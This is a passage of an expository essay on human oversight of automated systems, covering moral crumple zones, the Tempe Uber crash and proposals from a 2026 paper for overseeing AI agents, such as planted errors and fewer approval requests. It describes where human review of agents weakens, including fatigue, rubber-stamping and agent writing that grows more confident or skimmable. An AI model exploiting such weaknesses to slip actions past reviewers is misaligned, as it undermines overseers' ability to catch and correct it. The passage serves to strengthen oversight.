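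In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make the related criticism that lawmakers often assume a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, when the combination can have the weaknesses of both. The person may also serve mainly to absorb liability. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, because the operator takes the damage and protects the technological system, much as part of a car crushes to protect the passengers.

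The Tempe crash is a partial example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she chose not to watch the road, but Uber's decisions had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous.

A person whose only real function is to take the blame can make a system less safe, because the company that designs the system has less reason to improve it if someone else is held responsible for its failures. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

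A person who catches few errors can still be worth keeping in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that people in the loop may also keep a service running during a breakdown, explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, or slow a process that moves too fast. A woman who loses her benefits may reasonably want to put her case to somebody who can understand it, even if that person's decisions are no more accurate than the program's. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role they intend the person in the loop to fill and to provide what that role requires.

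People can also deal with situations that designers did not imagine. According to the National Research Council, ground controllers several times had to "fool the computer" during the Apollo missions, using non-standard instructions to work around bugs and failures. Counting the errors that supervisors correct on ordinary days would miss most of the value of this ability. But those controllers understood the spacecraft thoroughly and had the authority to experiment, unlike a clerk who approves hundreds of cases a day.

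People can also oversee a system after it has made its decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish checking individual outputs as they appear from reviewing a system's results over days or weeks. A reviewer who looks at a month of loan decisions can find that a program rejects one group too often, which nobody could see in a single case. She doesn't need to react quickly, and because she isn't approving anything, her review is less likely to become a formality. But she can't undo harm that has already happened, so this kind of review can't replace a quick response to a dangerous action.

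### Proposals for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply many of these ideas to AI agents in their August 2026 paper. They argue that developers should treat the needs of the person overseeing an agent as seriously as the agent's abilities, and that employers should protect that person's skill and attention. They present two of their proposals as new. The table compares some of the proposals with the closest evidence, none of which comes from experiments with AI agents.

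| Proposal | How it would work | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Reduced over-reliance on a simpler AI, alongside two similar measures |
| Working without AI | The user regularly does the task unaided | Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring for about 20 minutes |
| Planted errors | The employer hides known mistakes in the agent's work to see whether the user catches them | Missed alarms in training helped students catch later ones |
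| Tracking requests for evidence (new) | Software records whether the user asks for more information when the stakes rise | No direct test |
| Comparing style with fatigue (new) | Software records whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the user tires | No direct test |

Planted errors are promising because they test whether the overseer catches mistakes. They also make errors more common, and people are better at finding things they see more often. But an employer would need many planted errors to judge one person, since someone who catches only 60% of them still has an 8% chance of catching five in a row. People may also learn to recognise the planted errors and keep missing others.

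Tracking requests for evidence is less convincing, because many of Manzey's students would have scored as careful even though they followed the wrong diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for shorter reviews or fewer disagreements with the agent, but either could mean that the agent has improved or the user has become more skilled. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it.

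Some of their proposals concern the job itself, such as giving people breaks, rotating them between tasks, and removing targets that reward volume over careful review. They also want the overseer to be independent of anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. That is hard to arrange for AI agents, because the person who approves an agent's actions is often the one who wants the work finished.

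Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to interrupt people less often and for better reasons. An agent could complete a group of related changes and show them together, but would have to stop for approval before taking a step with serious consequences. Suppose an agent asks for 100 approvals a day, and two of them could cause lasting damage. If its developers can cut the requests to ten, including those two, the user can spend ten times as long on each, and one request in five will need close scrutiny instead of one in 50. But the developers must decide in advance which actions are harmless, and if they misjudge one, the agent will carry it out without asking.
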